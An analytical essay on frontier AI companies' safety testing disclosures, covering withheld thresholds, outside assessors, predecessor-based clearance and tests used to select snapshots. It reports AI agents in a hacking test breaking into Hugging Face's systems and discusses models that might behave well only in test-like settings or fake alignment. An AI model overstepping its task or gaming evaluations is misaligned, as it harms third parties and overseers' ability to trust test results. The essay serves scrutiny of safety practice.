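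Ho and Berg of Epoch AI took the safety concern seriously. They said that the right amount of disclosure depends on whom the tests are for, whether the public, policymakers or the company's own staff, and that the trade-offs are difficult. But they found that companies left out important details with no obvious use to an attacker, such as how they elicited the model's abilities, whether that elicitation was sufficient, and who had done the red teaming. They concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies' reported results, even for the companies that shared the most. They added that companies arguably have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, since a worrying result creates extra work.

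A pass mark usually reveals less than the material around it. Someone who learns that a company's danger threshold on a virology quiz is 31% still doesn't know any of the questions or answers. OpenAI doesn't explain in the framework how such a number would help an attacker, and it has since published one for every biology test in the Astra card.

The commercial argument is stronger for AI self-improvement, because detailed results could show competitors how much of its research a company has automated. But OpenAI published Astra's score on its internal research bugs and withheld only the threshold. The score was probably the more commercially sensitive of the two, since it shows what the model can do, while the threshold would mostly show when OpenAI would start to worry.

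OpenAI hasn't said why it withheld that threshold. There may be a good reason, but a general right to redact doesn't explain this omission.

### Governments and assessors who see more

Companies also show outside testers things that they don't publish. Anthropic shared its secret biology thresholds this way, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

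The latest arrangements go further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the company from the inside. The plan includes a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, and rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Outside testing could be a good substitute for publishing every detail. Ho and Berg think people might reasonably trust outside testers, such as UK AISI, more than companies that test their own models. But they note that these testers may often lack access to the newest models before release and have evaluated models less often. Some of the testers' reports don't name the models. Companies also have little reason to hand over a test they can run more easily themselves.

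The Preparedness Framework leaves much to OpenAI's discretion. The company promises independent testing of a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

An outsider with access to a model doesn't necessarily know the developer's criteria. A government institute could test Astra well without learning which result would make OpenAI delay the release. The defence works only if the company also registers its criteria with such a body, as STREAM proposes. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised tests but did not promise to register its criteria.

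Staff can provide a further check. OpenAI lets employees, but not the public, request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An employee who thought a verdict was wrong could use the summary to raise a specific objection under OpenAI's internal policy for such concerns.

### Cleared because a related model was cleared

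Developers don't run every test on every model, and doing so would be wasteful. Each of the 2025 policies has a rule for deciding when earlier results are good enough.

| Company | Rule in its 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No further testing unless the model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had a full assessment, or the Responsible Scaling Officer asks for it |
| OpenAI | A model derived from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability |
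| Google DeepMind | A new risk assessment for later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic's rule was the most precise. As METR quotes it, "notably more capable" meant an improvement on relevant automated tests equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also counted.

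Anthropic's rule also compared each model with the last one that had a *full* assessment. Suppose three models in a row each improve on the one before by the equivalent of tripling the effective compute. No model is four times ahead of its predecessor, but the second is nine times ahead of the last fully assessed model, so Anthropic's rule would give it its own assessment. OpenAI's rule is less clear about a chain like this, because the company could rely on each model's clearance to clear the next.

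OpenAI handled the issue more carefully for GPT-5. It mostly treated the ordinary thinking version's safety results as good proxies for those of gpt-5-thinking-pro, a version that uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. But it ran the biology tests on the pro version, because the ordinary one was already near the High threshold and extra computing power might raise the scores.

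Skipping tests after a small improvement can be reasonable if the earlier model was far below the danger line, but even a small improvement matters a lot if that model was close to it. So readers can't tell whether a company was right to skip the tests unless they know where the line is and how close the earlier model was.

A company could at least say when it has relied on an earlier assessment. When OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results wouldn't differ much, it should "just say that". He worried that corner-cutting and groupthink would become more dangerous over time.

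### Right verdicts with weak published support

A different objection is that the verdicts have mostly been right, so the gaps in the cards don't matter much. Several critics agree with the premise. Greenblatt accepted all of Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.5, for example, and Ho and Berg largely agreed with the company's precaution for Opus 4.

One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's very high thresholds. The reader argued that current tests require little long-term memory or continuous learning, both of which matter a great deal in real work, so even an impressive score may be weak evidence of danger. If that is correct, the company's confidence must come from something other than the scores, and the company should explain in the card what that is.

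A record of correct verdicts is also weaker evidence of good testing than it sounds. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous. A company that declares every model safe without testing any of them will be right 95% of the time, and has about a 60% chance of being right about ten models in a row.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, had a similar reaction to the Claude 4 card. He trusted Anthropic's judgement to some extent, partly from using the model and partly because he assumed the company had unpublished evidence. He found it discouraging that, after 120 pages, the best defence he could offer was that Anthropic might have had other reasons.

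### Do the results affect what companies do?

Stein-Perlman raised a doubt about the value of his own project. He didn't expect dangerous capability tests to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions, and he doubted that they did much to inform governments. If he is right, stating which results would indicate danger would improve the cards but not make people much safer.

OpenAI's policy partly supports this view. As METR quotes it, the chief executive or someone he designates can accept any remaining risk, whatever the Safety Advisory Group recommends. OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated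 in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

Astra is good evidence, though, that there can be an effect without a guarantee. The August announcement followed expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. OpenAI then paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened security requirements, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent for risky actions. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

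Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI also paused some training because of an accident rather than a test result. Earlier that summer, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some training for Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. The accident may have made the company much more willing to act on a worrying test result.

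Astra also came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. That might have been enough time, since OpenAI had already been working on the safeguards. But it shows that even the highest rating leads to a fairly short delay if the company decides its safeguards are good enough.

Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because Astra had come close to the Critical level. A company could use such a rewrite to move the threshold, but OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, and the definition it applied to Astra in September was essentially the one from 2025. Outsiders can rule out a quiet change to that definition only because OpenAI had published it, so they can't rule out a similar change to an unpublished score.

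### Tests that help choose the model

Test results can also influence a company's decisions so much that they stop being a good check on the model. This was nostalgebraist's main criticism of the Claude 4 card. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. He suspected that the company kept training until a snapshot passed enough of the tests, then released it.

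If so, the released model would pass by construction. It might be well behaved, or it might have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests. Suppose a model with a serious hidden flaw has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck. If the company tests one such model, a pass is fairly strong evidence against the flaw. If it tests 20 flawed snapshots and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. (Snapshots from the same training run resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower.)

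Even with a published pass mark, readers would need to know how many versions the company tested and whether it used the same tests to improve the model. To keep some tests useful as a check, nostalgebraist suggested using them much less often, ideally only once, after all other work is finished.

Two co-authors of the assessment replied that he had misdescribed the process. One said that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on data resembling a fixed set of tests for the more serious problems, such as pretending to be aligned. Instead, the team kept changing its methods as it looked for bad behaviour. This co-author conceded that the same problem could eventually arise if the company kept going until its best methods found nothing. The other said that the team gave less weight to tests that had heavily influenced training, though it hadn't held any back until the end.

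In the same discussion, nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic would have seen the same results if the model had been deceptive, which is similar to what critics of capability tests ask. The second co-author thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point during development, and the team had tested early snapshots as well as similar past models. This partly answers the question, because the team could have seen such a slip and didn't.

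The first co-author added that the alignment assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. He considered Opus 4 safe to release because it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried its hardest or someone with basic technical training misused it. The ASL-3 protections were relevant to the misuse part. By this reasoning, the case for release depended heavily on the dangerous capability tests, in which critics had found thresholds without clear meanings.

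OpenAI has since adopted part of what nostalgebraist wanted. To test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, it generated half the prompts in each fixed set with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Six days after release, it revised the card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This makes the results more informative, but OpenAI will have to keep building new tests, because an attacking model that it uses to train the next model can't also be an independent check on that model.
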